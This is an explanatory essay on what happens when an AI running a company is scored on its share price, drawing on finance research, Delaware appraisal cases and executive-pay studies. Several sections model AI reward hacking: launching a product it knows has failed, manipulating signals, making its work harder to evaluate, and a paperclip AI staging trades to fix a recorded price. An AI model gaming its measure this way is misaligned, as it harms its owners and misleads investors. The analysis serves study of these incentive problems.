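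Investors can quickly revalue a whole industry. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the software sector lost about a fifth of its market value within weeks, on fears that AI agents would replace business software. It also describes sharp repricings of AI-related assets after two Chinese companies released models that came close to the best Western ones at a fraction of the cost: DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in mid-2026. After R1's release, shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell about 17% on 27 January 2025. Nvidia's managers did not cause that fall, and an AI running the company and judged by its share price would have scored worse almost whatever it did.

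### Why errors can last

Summers (1986) argued that traders may not remove large errors in share prices by betting against them, because speculators find mispricing as hard to identify as economists do.

Suppose the pump maker's value stays at $20 a share, but enthusiasm has pushed the price to $26, and the error shrinks by 2% a month on average. The $6 error would take almost three years to halve. The expected correction next month is 12 cents, less than half a percent of the price, while ordinary news can easily move a share by 5% or 10%. A statistician studying monthly returns would therefore see something very close to a random walk, which is what an efficient market is supposed to produce, and a trader would see no obvious opportunity in the same data.

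Slow errors of this kind should show up over longer periods as good years followed by bad ones. Fama describes work with Kenneth French that seemed to find this pattern. From 1926 to 1985, returns over three to five years had a correlation of about −0.25 to −0.4 with returns over the previous period of the same length. But the pattern disappeared when they left out the years before 1941. Sixty years contain only a dozen separate five-year periods, which is too few to tell whether the pattern is real.

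Even a trader who is sure that a share is mispriced may be unable to wait for the price to correct. Suppose a fund borrows shares in a pump maker and sells them at $26, planning to buy them back at $20. If enthusiastic buyers push the price to $32 first, the fund has lost $6 a share on paper. Its lenders ask for more collateral, its clients withdraw their money, and it has to buy the shares back at $32. The fund loses money even though it was right about the company's value, and its purchases push the price up further.

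Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage. The central point, as Brunnermeier summarises it, is that traders with short horizons hesitate to bet against a mispricing that may grow before it shrinks. The obstacles are worst when the error is large and many people share it, which is also when owners would most want someone to correct it.

### What can be said for the price

If large errors in share prices were easy to spot, professional investors should be able to get rich by trading on them, but most don't seem to. Fama's 1991 review found some evidence that fund managers had information that wasn't yet in prices, but more evidence that they didn't. This counts in favour of share prices, though it shows only that their errors are hard to predict. The $26 price in the example above was 30% too high, even though nobody could reliably beat it.

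Studies of how prices react to company news give more direct evidence. The typical finding is that prices adjust within a day, on average. In takeovers, shares in the target company rose more than 15% on average in the three days around the announcement, compared with about 0.04% on an ordinary day. With a jump that large, the choice of theory for normal returns hardly matters, so the joint-hypothesis problem mostly goes away. Fama considers these studies the cleanest evidence on market efficiency and thinks they mostly support it.

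He also points out that their main weakness is that they measure the average reaction, while the spread of returns across companies widens when news arrives. If investors overreacted to half the announcements and underreacted to the other half, the average would still look perfect. This matters a great deal if an AI chooses its actions by their effect on the price, because it can look for the kinds of announcement that investors overrate. The average reaction isn't always accurate either. Victor Bernard and Jacob Thomas found that part of the reaction to a company's quarterly earnings was predictable from its earnings in the previous year, especially for small companies.

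Other evidence suggests that short-lived errors are modest. Kenneth French and Richard Roll looked for price movements that reversed within six months. They estimated that these made up at most about 12% of the daily variance of an average New York share, and about 4% after correcting for the gap between buying and selling prices. Their method would miss an error that took three years to halve.

The evidence suggests that a share price usually reflects clear public news about one company quickly, but that the level of the whole market is a much less reliable guide to what companies are worth. Owners can partly correct for this by comparing their company's share price with those of similar companies.

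They would also need a better alternative. Accountants have discretion over earnings, and an analyst's estimate of V depends heavily on the discount rate, so a price with known faults may still be the best measure available.

### What happens in court

In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders who object to a buyout can ask a court to determine the fair value of their shares, a procedure called appraisal. The court can rely on the share price, the price the buyer paid, or an expert's forecast of the company's future cash flows.

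In 2013 Michael Dell and a private equity firm bought Dell, the computer maker he had founded and still ran, for $13.75 a share. Shearman & Sterling's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses And Remands Dell MBO Appraisal Decision* (2017) describes how the trial court disregarded the deal price and made its own estimate of the shares' value, based on cash flow. The court's estimate was $17.62 a share, about 28% more than the deal price, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Dell Inc. v. Magnetar Global Event Driven Master Fund Ltd* (2017).

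The state's Supreme Court reversed the decision. It held that the share price before the deal and the deal price both "deserved heavy, if not dispositive, weight", as Potter Anderson's *Dell, Inc. v. Magnetar* reports, and warned about the hazards of making judges choose between rival experts' forecasts. It did not say that market prices are always right, and Stout's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dell Appraisal Ruling* quotes the conditions that persuaded it in this case, including an efficient market, fair play, an approach to every logical buyer, and a real chance for a higher bid to win.

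Two years later, in the Aruba Networks case (2019), the same court rejected a valuation based on the share price alone. Hewlett-Packard had bought Aruba, which made wireless networking equipment, for $24.67 a share. The trial judge set the fair value at $17.13, the average share price over the 30 days before news of the deal came out. The Supreme Court raised it to $19.10, which was the deal price minus the estimated gains from combining the two companies. One reason was that Hewlett-Packard had seen confidential information, including signs of a strong quarter that public investors didn't yet know about.

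The judges in both cases used a price as evidence of what a company had been worth on a past date. They asked who had known what, and whether anyone had interfered with the process. Neither company had told its managers to maximize the share price. A court that learned of such an instruction would have had good reason to trust the price less.

### If AI systems do most of the trading

Nearly all of this evidence comes from markets where the traders were people or fairly simple programs. In a paper for the central bankers' symposium at Jackson Hole in August 2026, the Princeton economist Brunnermeier describes a scenario in which AI traders make prices harder to interpret. He calls the exercise speculative and thinks AI's benefits to finance will probably outweigh the risks.

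An investor who sees the pump maker's shares jump usually infers that somebody has probably heard about a large order. She can do this only if she has a rough idea of how other traders turn information into trades. In Brunnermeier's scenario, AI traders use patterns that no human can translate, so she can't work back from the price to the information. The AI traders can still predict her quite well because they have learned from vast amounts of human writing. Brunnermeier calls this imbalance "asymmetric understanding".

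Human traders in this scenario have less reason to buy when a price falls, because they don't know why it fell. Some leave the market or move to venues that exclude AI. Fewer people are then willing to bet against pricing errors, so the errors may grow and last longer.

Grossman and Stiglitz's model gives a reason to expect AI to make share prices more informative, because prices in the model become more informative as information gets cheaper. Brunnermeier agrees that AI makes information cheaper to acquire, although it also makes false information cheaper to produce, and he has no measurements of which effect is larger. If AI traders are good forecasters, a price could also be accurate without anyone understanding it. Owners who only wanted a score might be satisfied with that, but they would find it hard to check whether the price was accurate.

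### A good forecast can be a bad target

So far the test has been whether an outsider can trust the price, but an AI running the company knows things investors don't, and its decisions determine what they will see.

There is good evidence that human managers know more than prices reflect. In his 1991 review, Fama treats it as established in detail that corporate insiders trade profitably. He also cites Jeffrey Jaffe's 1974 finding that outsiders could profit for up to eight months after learning that insiders had been trading heavily.

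Suppose the pump maker's AI can either refit the factories or launch an internet-connected pump. A refit always adds 60 cents a share to the company's value. Half of all connected pumps add $3 a share and the other half lose $1, so the average is a gain of $1. Investors know only these figures. They raise the price by 60 cents if the AI announces a refit and by $1 if it announces a launch. The AI has run field tests that investors don't know about, and the tests show that this pump will fail.

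| Project | Change in price when announced | Change in value, given the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Refit the factories | +$0.60 | +$0.60 |
| Launch the pump | +$1.00 | −$1.00 |

An AI trying to raise V will refit the factories, but one scored on next month's price will launch the pump. Investors have overvalued the launch by $2 a share, though their forecast of $1 a share was the best anyone could make without the tests.

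If many companies face this same choice, each with its own pump and its own tests, AIs scored on the price will launch every time, whatever the test results, because investors value a launch at $1 a share and a refit at only 60 cents. Half the launches succeed, so they add $1 on average, exactly as investors predicted, and an economist checking this market for efficiency would find nothing wrong. But AIs that used their test results would launch the good pumps and otherwise refit the factories, adding $1.80 on average. Scoring the AIs on the price therefore costs the owners an average of 80 cents a share, even though the price is an unbiased forecast.

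The error e = P − V averages zero across all launches, so an outsider can't predict it. The AI can, because it knows that e will be +$2 when a pump has failed its tests and −$2 when it has passed. If investors trusted the AI to launch only pumps that had passed, they would raise the price by $3 for every launch, which would give the AI an even stronger reason to launch pumps that had failed.

The owners could wait and score the AI on the price after the pump's results were public. This would work well for a product that fails within a year, but badly for one that takes ten years to fail. Investors who knew about the tests might also become suspicious if the AI said nothing about them. But the AI decides which tests to run and which results to publish, and when, so it can influence the forecast as well as choose the project.

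## What an agent rewarded by the price has reason to do

The AI that launched a failing pump only had to choose between two projects. An AI running a whole company can also work to make the company look better than it is. Since the 1980s, economists have used mathematical models to study how far human managers would go to do this. The managers in these models respond to every incentive and have no scruples, which is inaccurate for many people but may be more accurate for an AI trained to maximise a score.

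### What a share price adds to profit figures

The main argument for rewarding managers by the share price is that the price can respond to good work long before the profits arrive. *Stock-Based Pay, Liquidity, and the Role of Market Making* (2021) starts from the problem that a company's value may emerge too late to base a manager's pay on it.

Holmström and Tirole (1993), in *Market Liquidity and Performance Monitoring*, showed how a stock market can help owners reward a manager's work. In their model, a manager decides at the start how hard to work on the profits of each of two periods. After the first period, the owners see only the first profit. Speculators can pay for an early, imperfect estimate of the second and trade on it, which moves the price. The price then contains information about the manager's work that isn't yet in any accounts. The best contract in the model always gives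 the manager some shares, and usually some pay tied to the early price.

Owners pay for this information indirectly. Speculators profit at the expense of other shareholders, who expect to lose and so pay less when the company first sells its shares. The amount of information depends on liquidity, which is how easily people can trade the shares without moving the price. In a liquid market, speculators can hide their trades among those people make for unrelated reasons, so they earn more from good information and buy more of it. This makes the price a better measure of the manager's work. Calcagno and Heider (2007), in *Market based CEO pay and stock price informativeness*, agree that liquidity favours pay based on the share price, but in their model more trading for unrelated reasons makes the price less informative.

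Speculators in Holmström and Tirole's model can work out how hard the manager will try, because they know the contract. Their research is worth paying for only because future profit also depends on something else, such as the demand for pumps. If the manager secretly slacks, speculators see a poor estimate of future profit, mistake it for weak demand and sell. The manager loses money when the price falls, which discourages slacking. But the price rewards real work in the same way as it rewards anything else that makes the company's prospects look better.

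### Valuing a company and judging its manager

Even an accurate valuation can be a poor measure of a manager's performance. Suppose the pump maker owns a repair business and a copper mine. The repair business's profits depend mostly on how well the AI runs it, and the mine's depend mostly on the price of copper. The repair profits typically differ from their average by $0.5 million, and the mine's by $2 million. Investors get a report on each business, and each report is typically off by $1 million.

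When a report is surprisingly good, investors should believe only part of the surprise. This share is the variance of the profit divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. It is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 20%, for the repair business and 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%, for the mine. An extra $1 million of profit therefore adds an average of $200,000 to the company's market value when the report comes out if the repair business earns it, and $800,000 if the mine does. An AI scored at that point has four times as much reason to raise the mine's profit, even though the mine's results are a much poorer measure of how well the AI is doing its job.

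Paul (1992), in *On the Efficiency of Stock-Based Compensation*, found this pattern in a general model where investors observe the profitability of every project with equal precision. Under stock-based pay, the projects that are the noisiest indicators of the manager's effort count the most, and investors have the strongest incentive to research those projects. The weight on each project also doesn't depend on how much an extra hour of effort would achieve there, which an owner designing a bonus would want to consider.

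### Traders who expect the work in advance

*Market Based Compensation, Trading and Liquidity* (Calcagno and Heider, 2004) points out that a share price measures a manager's performance against what investors expected. If investors expect the pump maker's AI to add a dollar a share, the price includes that dollar before the AI has done anything, so it doesn't rise when the AI adds the dollar.

If an AI adds nothing, the price should fall by a dollar, but it may fall by less at first. Investors can't observe the AI's work directly, so they combine what they see with what they expected. If they give the two equal weight, the price initially falls by only 50 cents. It falls the rest of the way when investors learn that the AI added nothing, perhaps after someone has recorded the AI's score.

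In *Liquidity, Information Aggregation, and Market-Based Pay in an Efficient Market*, Heider and Calcagno (2016) call this a feedback loop between the manager's actions and the price. It keeps the price from fully reflecting the cost of slacking, even in an efficient market. In their model, the best response is to tie more of the manager's pay to the share price, especially when traders are poorly informed. They suggest this may be why companies that are hard to value rely so much on stock-based pay. For the pump maker, doubling the AI's reward for each dollar of the share price would restore its incentive to work, but would also double the reward for every other way of raising the price.

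### A model of work and distortion

A small model shows how an agent would divide its effort. The AI chooses an amount of real work, e, and an amount of signal-moving, m. (Here e is effort, not the pricing error of earlier examples.) Signal-moving is anything that makes the company look more valuable than it is, such as putting off repairs to improve this year's profit. Then

V = e − dm

P = V + km

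where V and P are the changes in value and price, in dollars a share, since the AI took over. The damage that each unit of signal-moving does to the company is d, and k is the AI's skill at moving the signal. Each activity has a private cost to the AI equal to half its square. For a human this would be effort, and for an AI it could be a penalty that its trainers attach to using computing time. The AI therefore maximises

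P − e²/2 − m²/2 = e + (k − d)m − e²/2 − m²/2

Another unit of work raises the price by 1 and costs e, so the AI works until e = 1. Another unit of signal-moving raises the price by k − d and costs m, so the AI sets m = k − d if k is greater than d, and otherwise leaves the signal alone. With d = 0.5, the results are:

| Skill at moving the signal (k) | Signal-moving (m) | Change in value (V) | Change in price (P) |
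|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 2.5 | −0.25 | 7.25 |

The AI does the same amount of real work in every row, and that work adds a dollar a share. But once k passes 2.5, signal-moving destroys more than a dollar a share, and the company would have been worth more without the AI. If a trainer tried these four AIs at four identical companies and kept the one with the highest share price, the trainer would be keeping the only AI that had made its company less valuable.

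In this model, moderately harmful tricks cause the largest losses. The owners lose d(k − d) a share, which at k = 2 is 75 cents if d is 0.5, a dollar if d is 1, and 75 cents if d is 1.5. The AI makes less use of very damaging tricks because investors notice the damage and mark the price down. If the damage stayed hidden until after the AI received its score, the AI would set m = k whatever the damage. At k = 2 and d = 1.5, the owners would then lose $3 a share instead of 75 cents.

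### Investors who aren't fooled

The investors in the table believe whatever they see. Suppose instead that they know k and d and can work out what the AI will do. At k = 2 they expect it to set m = 1.5, which makes the company look $3 a share better than it is. They see an apparent gain of $3.25, deduct $3, and raise the price by 25 cents, which is exactly the change in value.

Although the AI seems to have no reason to go on distorting, the price falls if it stops. The company's value is then up by $1, and its figures accurately show this. But investors can't see that the AI has stopped, so they still deduct $3. They therefore take the accurate figures as bad news, and the price falls by $2.

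Net of its private costs, the AI scores −1.375 if it distorts and −2.5 if it doesn't. It therefore keeps distorting, and the owners keep losing 75 cents a share. If the AI could prove that it had stopped, the price would rise by a dollar and the AI's score would be 0.5, so both it and the owners would be better off.

Economists call this signal jamming. In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, Stein (1989) used it to show that caring more about the current share price can make managers more short-sighted, even when investors see through everything they do. He was answering a popular argument, made by Michael Jensen in 1986, that managers who care about the share price won't sacrifice the future to raise current earnings, because investors in an efficient market would notice and mark the shares down. Jensen thought short-sightedness was a problem only when managers cared too little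 about the share price or misunderstood it.

In Stein's model, a company's earnings have a lasting part, which drifts over time, and a temporary part. Investors see only the total and use it to forecast future earnings. The manager can secretly raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, perhaps by giving customers less attention or overcharging them. The first dollar she brings forward costs 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the discount rate, and each further dollar costs more, so a manager who wanted only to maximise the company's value would bring nothing forward.

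But suppose she sells a fraction π of her shares each year at the market price. She then brings earnings forward until the last dollar costs next year's earnings

(1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

where α is how much investors raise their forecast for each future year when this year's earnings are a dollar higher. If r is 8%, π is 10% and α is 0.1, she will give up $1.35 next year for one more dollar now. If α is 0.5, she will give up $1.95. An AI scored only on the current price corresponds to π = 1, and then no future cost is too high.

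Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would do better if managers didn't inflate earnings and investors didn't expect them to. But if investors trusted reported earnings, each manager would gain by inflating her own.

The result depends on investors being unable to see what the manager gives up. If the pump maker cancelled a factory, investors would notice and could price the loss. Less frequent customer visits are much harder to spot, because the money saved looks like efficiency. Stein therefore expects managers to sacrifice the investments that show up least clearly in the accounts, which also makes the problem hard to test with accounting data.

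In Stein's model, a company's share price can rise when it announces more investment even if its managers are investing too little. If a manager rejects every project that returns less than 35%, investors know that any project she announces must return at least that much, so they have all the more reason to welcome it. This casts doubt on Jensen's argument that managers have no need to cut investment to please the market, which he based on research finding that share prices generally do rise on such announcements. Jensen also pointed out that some start-ups have high share prices while losing money. Stein replies that a start-up's current earnings are a poor guide to its future, so α is small and its managers have little to gain from inflating earnings, unlike the managers of an established pump maker.

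### When greater skill makes things worse

In the e-and-m model, an AI that is better at moving the signal leaves its owners worse off. This is the central worry about adversarial Goodhart, that a more capable agent can produce a worse outcome under the same measure. But the table holds the AI's skill at real work fixed while k rises from 0.5 to 3.

Suppose each unit of real work adds a to the company's value instead of 1. The AI then sets e = a, and the change in value becomes

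V = a² − d(k − d)

If both skills rise from 1 to 3, with d still at 0.5, V rises from $0.75 to $7.75. The owners are much better off with the more capable AI, although the price overstates the gain, since the price rises by $15.25 when both skills are 3. Starting from a = 1, k has to grow about four times as fast as a before the owners lose. Progress in AI could also reduce d if better systems found less wasteful ways to impress investors.

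Penalties for distortion help, but a fixed penalty prevents it only while k is low. If the AI expects to lose a dollar for each unit of signal-moving, it leaves the signal alone until k reaches 1.5. At k = 3, it sets m = 1.5, and V falls back to 25 cents. Preventing distortion altogether requires an expected penalty that grows as fast as k, so investors and auditors must get better at catching the AI as it gets better at misleading them.

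Greater capability can also hurt the owners without making the AI any better at deception, if the AI starts to run out of useful work. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, conjecture that an agent with few resources will put all of them into real work, but that above some threshold it will use part of them to make its work harder to evaluate. Its goal stays the same, but it now gains less from further real work than from manipulation.

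For example, suppose the pump maker's AI has B units of effort, and that e units of real work add 2√e dollars a share to the company's value. Each unit of manipulation lowers the value by 25 cents and raises the price by 50 cents. Up to B = 4, real work raises the price more than manipulation would, so the AI does only real work, and the gain in value reaches $4 a share. Beyond that, another unit of real work adds less than 50 cents, so all the extra effort goes into manipulation. At B = 8, the price is up by $6 but the value by only $3. At B = 20, the price is up by $12, but the value is back where it started, so the owners have gained nothing.

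Wang and Huang call such a range a "capability trap". They acknowledge that they haven't proved it exists, since their argument needs the extra assumption that an agent becomes harder to evaluate as it becomes more capable, and they haven't verified one step of the mathematics. They do prove that an agent partly driven by its score will neglect any aspect of quality the score doesn't cover. They also argue that coverage will shrink as agents get more tools, because the number of combinations grows faster than the number of tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, and any pair may interact in ways that nobody tests.

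A single number would cause no distortion if it weighted every aspect of quality as the owners do, so the claim that a single number must be an especially poor evaluation is too strong. A share price causes distortion because investors can't see everything and don't weigh what they see as the owners would.

These results are all theoretical, and none shows how quickly an AI's skill at manipulation will grow compared with its skill at real work. There is some reason to worry at a company like the pump maker, where a factory takes years to build but an announcement can move the price within minutes. However, investors can use AI to check the announcement.

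### When optimising a measure is harmless

Harder optimisation can cause problems even if the AI deceives no one. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of an agent choosing among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent can value them to within about $2. The other five each lose $20, and it can value them only to within about $100. If the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, it will choose one of the bad five about 90% of the time, because at least one of them will probably get a high estimate by chance. For the same reason, an AI that chooses plans by their likely effect on the share price may come to favour plans that investors find hard to value. It will find larger errors as it considers more plans.

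But harder optimisation can also be harmless, as in the bell-curve case that Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign, where the goal varies more than the error. For worse cases, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

These results describe what happens when someone selects from a fixed set of possibilities. Majka and El-Mhamdi say they haven't modelled adversaries, and the e-and-m model shows why adversaries matter. If every manager in the historical record had a k of 0.5 or less, prices in that record would match values exactly, and an economist would conclude that the share price was a safe target. An AI with a k of 3 would then create an error of $7.50 a share. The economist would have measured the old errors correctly, but couldn't use them to predict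 the errors a new agent could create.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI can't know in advance when further optimisation will become harmful, because they can't write down the true goal and so can't study how far the measure departs from it. They consider the strong form a plausible default and want a limit on optimisation. The mathematical results they cite cover only particular families of distributions, so treating the strong form as a plausible default is a judgement about which family is realistic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more cautious. It says that a correlation in past data doesn't make a measure safe to maximise, but also that not every measure becomes harmful when optimised. The effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

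A company's owners are somewhat better placed than the developers Maier and colleagues describe, because they eventually see how much cash the company pays them and can compare it with earlier share prices.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more pessimistic result. It considers an agent that knows what every plan would lead to and picks the plan with the highest score. For the result to be acceptable, the score must contain a minimum amount of information about the designer's wishes. This is roughly the information needed to identify one acceptable outcome, multiplied by the number of acceptable outcomes the designer would have to list before reaching one that is possible. If describing an outcome takes a terabyte and only one in a million acceptable outcomes is possible, the designer needs about a million terabytes.

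"Maximise the share price" contains very little information by this standard. But the theorem relies on strong assumptions. In its basic form, an agent that learns one outcome is good learns nothing about any other outcome. Marklund and colleagues also treat a case in which outcomes come in clusters of equal value, but an agent that learns about one cluster still learns nothing about the others. The theorem also assumes that knowing which outcomes an agent can reach gives no information about which ones the designer wants. A stock market may well violate this assumption, since it includes investors who want some of the same things as the owners and react to what the company does.

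Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, even a score containing very little information can improve on doing nothing, if something keeps the agent close to harmless default behaviour. They prove that a suitable score and limit exist, but a designer would still have to find them. In the e-and-m model, the right limit is easy to see because an AI with a k of 0.5 gives the owners the whole benefit of its real work, and any further skill at moving the signal only costs them money.

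### Paperclips at a fixed price

All the agents described so far leave the market running and try to influence what investors believe. Participants in an online forum discussed an AI that could kill the investors. They started from the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns all the matter in the universe into them. One participant suggested telling the AI to make paperclips that cost one cent in the human economy. The AI would then have to keep people alive, because killing everyone would destroy the economy that gives the paperclips their price.

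Another participant asked how the AI would determine the price. If it used the latest trade, it could wait for one sale at a cent and then prevent any more. The recorded price would stay at a cent forever, and the AI could keep making paperclips. The first participant proposed requiring an active market. The critic replied that the AI could create programs to trade paperclips with one another at whatever price it needed.

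The proposer answered that an AI clever enough to understand reward systems should realise that nobody could have meant it to take complete control of one. It probably would, but an AI whose final goal is the recorded price has no reason to act on what its owners meant.

Defining a share price as what the latest buyer paid leaves the same loophole. If the pump maker's owners told their AI to get the price to $30 and keep it there, it could arrange for one person to buy one share at $30 and then have the company's shares withdrawn from trading. Requiring a minimum number of trades would rule out that plan, but the AI might then arrange those trades too.

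## What happened when executives were paid in shares

Listed companies have used the share price as a reward for decades by paying their executives in shares and share options. In the United States, the median chief executive's exposure to the company's share price tripled between 1980 and 1994, then doubled by 2000, according to *CEO incentives and earnings management* (Bergstresser and Philippon, 2006).

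An executive profits from a high share price by selling shares. An AI has no personal wealth, so its nearest equivalent to the sale date is the date its owners record its score. An AI also can't go to prison for fraud, as an executive can, so the legal risk falls on the people and companies around it. It may also be faster and better at finding ways to move the price. The evidence from executives is therefore a better guide to the kinds of temptation a share price creates than to how far an AI would go.

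### Investment when shares vest

Companies often grant executives shares that they can't sell for three years or more. The shares vest when the executives become free to sell them. Many executives sell some of the shares soon afterwards, so they have most reason to care about the price around that time. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) used this to test whether concern for the price changes real decisions. It used vesting dates, which companies usually fix years in advance, instead of the dates when chief executives actually sold. Sale dates would have been misleading because a chief executive who knows that her company has poor prospects has reason both to sell and to cut investment.

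The study covers 26,724 quarterly observations of American chief executives from 2006 to 2010. When the value of the shares and options vesting in a quarter was one standard deviation higher, growth in spending on research and equipment was lower by an annualised 0.2% of the company's assets. That is about 11% of the average rate of investment, or $1.8 million a year at the median company. The chief executive also sold about $140,000 more of her shares in that quarter.

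Lower investment isn't always bad for the owners. Executives may be wasting money on growth, and caring about the share price may restrain them. Boards may also schedule vesting for periods when they expect few good projects. But Edmans and colleagues got similar results when they counted only shares and options granted at least two years earlier, when a board could hardly have foreseen one weak quarter. They also found no improvement in costs or sales growth, though they would have expected one if executives were becoming more efficient in general. The effect was generally weaker under younger chief executives, who have more of their careers to lose, and at companies with large shareholders, who have reason to look beyond current profits. This pattern fits short-sightedness best, though the study couldn't observe whether the cancelled projects were worthwhile.

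An accounting rule adopted in 2004 provided a cleaner experiment. It made American companies count the cost of share options against their profits. Companies could avoid some of the charge by letting old options vest early, and 723 did this for their chief executives. The deadline depended on the month in which a company's financial year ended, which has little to do with how well it is run. Ladika and Sautner found in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* that early vesting removed 78% of chief executives' incentives from unvested shares and options, and reduced investment by $14 million at the median company. These companies then beat analysts' forecasts more often, and their share prices rose for a time. Over the next year, their chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the resulting shares.

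The $14 million cut is much larger than the $1.8 million one, probably because removing most vesting restrictions at once is a far bigger change than having one quarter with a lot of vesting. In the earlier study, the average chief executive had $785,000 of shares and options vesting in a quarter and another $5.7 million still unvested. She would lose money on the unvested $5.7 million if she damaged the company too badly. In Stein's model, she is selling only a small part of her holding, unlike an AI scored on a single day's price.

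### Acquisitions and buybacks

In June 2012 the software company Bazaarvoice bought its main competitor, PowerReviews. Its shares rose above $20, and its officers and directors sold $90 million of stock. Seven months later the US Department of Justice sued on competition grounds. Bazaarvoice had to give up PowerReviews, and its shares fell below $7.

*The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2022) analyses about 280,000 monthly observations from 2006 to 2015. In months when the vesting of executives' shares was one standard deviation higher, a company was 0.2 percentage points more likely to announce an acquisition, compared with an average of 5.7%, and 1.2 points more likely to buy back its own shares, compared with an average of 24.5%.

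After an acquisition, the same increase in vesting went with share returns about 0.25% lower in each of the next two years. After a buyback, returns were 0.44% lower in each of the first two years and 0.19% lower in the third. If investors had understood the incentive, they would have marked the shares down immediately. Unlike the investors in Stein's model, they apparently didn't see through what managers were doing.

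The buyback result is now in serious doubt. Dittmann, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Equity-based compensation and the timing of share repurchases*, point out that many companies stop trading in their own shares for some weeks before announcing earnings and resume afterwards. Companies also tend to grant shares to executives just after an announcement, and those shares vest on later anniversaries of the grant. Buybacks and vesting would therefore tend to happen in the same months even if neither affected the other.

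Among 2,377 companies between 2006 and 2019, buybacks were 42% larger in the second month of a financial quarter than in the first. Once Dittmann and colleagues adjusted for each company's own calendar, the link between vesting and buybacks disappeared. Edmans, Fang and Huang had adjusted for the month of the year, but that doesn't account for this pattern because companies' financial years end in different months. Companies were less likely to buy back shares when the chief executive was selling, and buybacks that coincided with vesting or selling were followed by unusually good returns. This criticism doesn't apply to the acquisitions, and the calendar pattern is less likely to explain the investment cuts, which the researchers measured over whole quarters.

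There is better evidence that buybacks distort other decisions when executives have a precise number to reach. A buyback raises earnings per share by reducing the number of shares, so a company that would narrowly miss its target can reach it. Almeida, Fos and Kronlund (2015) compared companies that, without a buyback, would have just missed analysts' forecasts with companies that would have just met them. Over the following year, the first group cut spending on buildings and equipment by about 10% of the average, research by 3% and jobs by 5%. But the study found no measurable effect on shareholder value, so the cuts may have hurt workers more than owners.

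### Profits on paper

An executive can raise reported profit by cutting research, which changes what the company does, or just by changing an estimate. Suppose the pump maker sells $50 million of pumps on credit. If it assumes that customers will fail to pay 5% of what they owe, it takes $2.5 million off its profit. If it assumes 2%, it takes off only $1 million, so its profit is $1.5 million higher on the same sales. Accountants call the parts of profit that don't match current cash flows accruals.

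Bergstresser and Philippon tested whether chief executives with more at stake in the share price made more use of accruals. They measured that stake by dividing what a chief executive would gain from a 1% rise in the shares by the sum of that gain and her salary and bonus. A chief executive with $30 million in shares and $1 million in salary and bonus would gain $300,000, so her ratio would be 0.3 / 1.3, or 23%, which is close to the average. In almost 9,000 yearly observations, they found that companies with higher ratios relied more on accruals, even after adjusting for the accruals that the companies' sales growth and equipment would explain. In years when accruals were high, chief executives exercised unusually large numbers of options, and they and other insiders sold large quantities of shares.

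In 2002, for example, the SEC sued Xerox for manipulating its reported earnings. As part of the settlement, Xerox lowered its reported revenue for 1997 to 2001 by $2.1 billion and its net income by $1.4 billion. Its chief executive had exercised over $20 million of options during those years, almost three times as much as in the previous five years.

High accruals are only weak evidence of manipulation, because honest managers have to make estimates too. The evidence is stronger when a company has to correct its published accounts. Burns and Kedia (2006), in *The impact of performance-based compensation on misreporting*, found that chief executives were more likely to misreport when the value of their options was more sensitive to the share price. They found no such link for shares, salary or bonuses.

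A likely reason is that options limit the holder's losses. Suppose one chief executive owns a share in the pump maker and another has an option to buy one for $20. If false accounts push the price from $20 to $26, both can gain $6. If investors discover the fraud before either executive cashes in, and the price drops to $10, the one with the share loses $10, while the other loses nothing because she doesn't have to use her option. An AI that earns points for every dollar above $20, and loses none when the price falls below $20, has the same reason to gamble.

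Researchers disagree about which options are linked to manipulation. Efendi, Srivastava and Swanson (2007), in *Why do corporate managers misstate financial statements?*, found misstatements much more likely when chief executives had very large holdings of options that were already worth exercising. Zhang, Bartol and colleagues (2008), in *CEOs on the Edge*, found more manipulation among chief executives who had more options that were not yet worth exercising, and among those who owned less stock. Either result is easy to explain, since the first group had gains to protect and the second had little to lose, so the results are only weak evidence for these explanations.

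Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker (2010) cast doubt on the connection in *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities*. They paired chief executives whose companies and circumstances were similar but whose equity incentives differed. After this matching, stronger incentives were no longer associated with more accounting irregularities, and some evidence linked them to fewer.

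A made-up example shows how matching can change the answer. Suppose 10% of fast-growing companies and 2% of mature ones have to correct their accounts, however they pay their executives. Suppose also that 80 of 100 fast-growing companies pay mostly in shares, but only 20 of 100 mature ones do. On average, 8.4 of the 100 companies that pay mostly in shares will have to correct their accounts, compared with 3.6 of the other 100. Share-based pay appears to more than double the risk, but the difference disappears if we compare companies only with others of the same type.

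Regressions like those of Bergstresser and Philippon also adjust for differences between companies, but they usually assume that each difference has the same effect at every company. Matching relies less on this assumption, but it can't adjust for anything the researchers didn't measure. It also discards executives who have no close counterpart, and these may include the ones with the most extreme pay.

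The studies also measured different things. Edmans and colleagues suggest that earlier results conflicted because researchers looked at an executive's total holdings, when in theory the danger comes from shares she expects to sell soon. A large holding she means to keep for ten years may make her more careful. Nor can anyone count the frauds that were never discovered. I think there is a reasonably good case that options encourage misreporting, but only a weak one that owning shares does.

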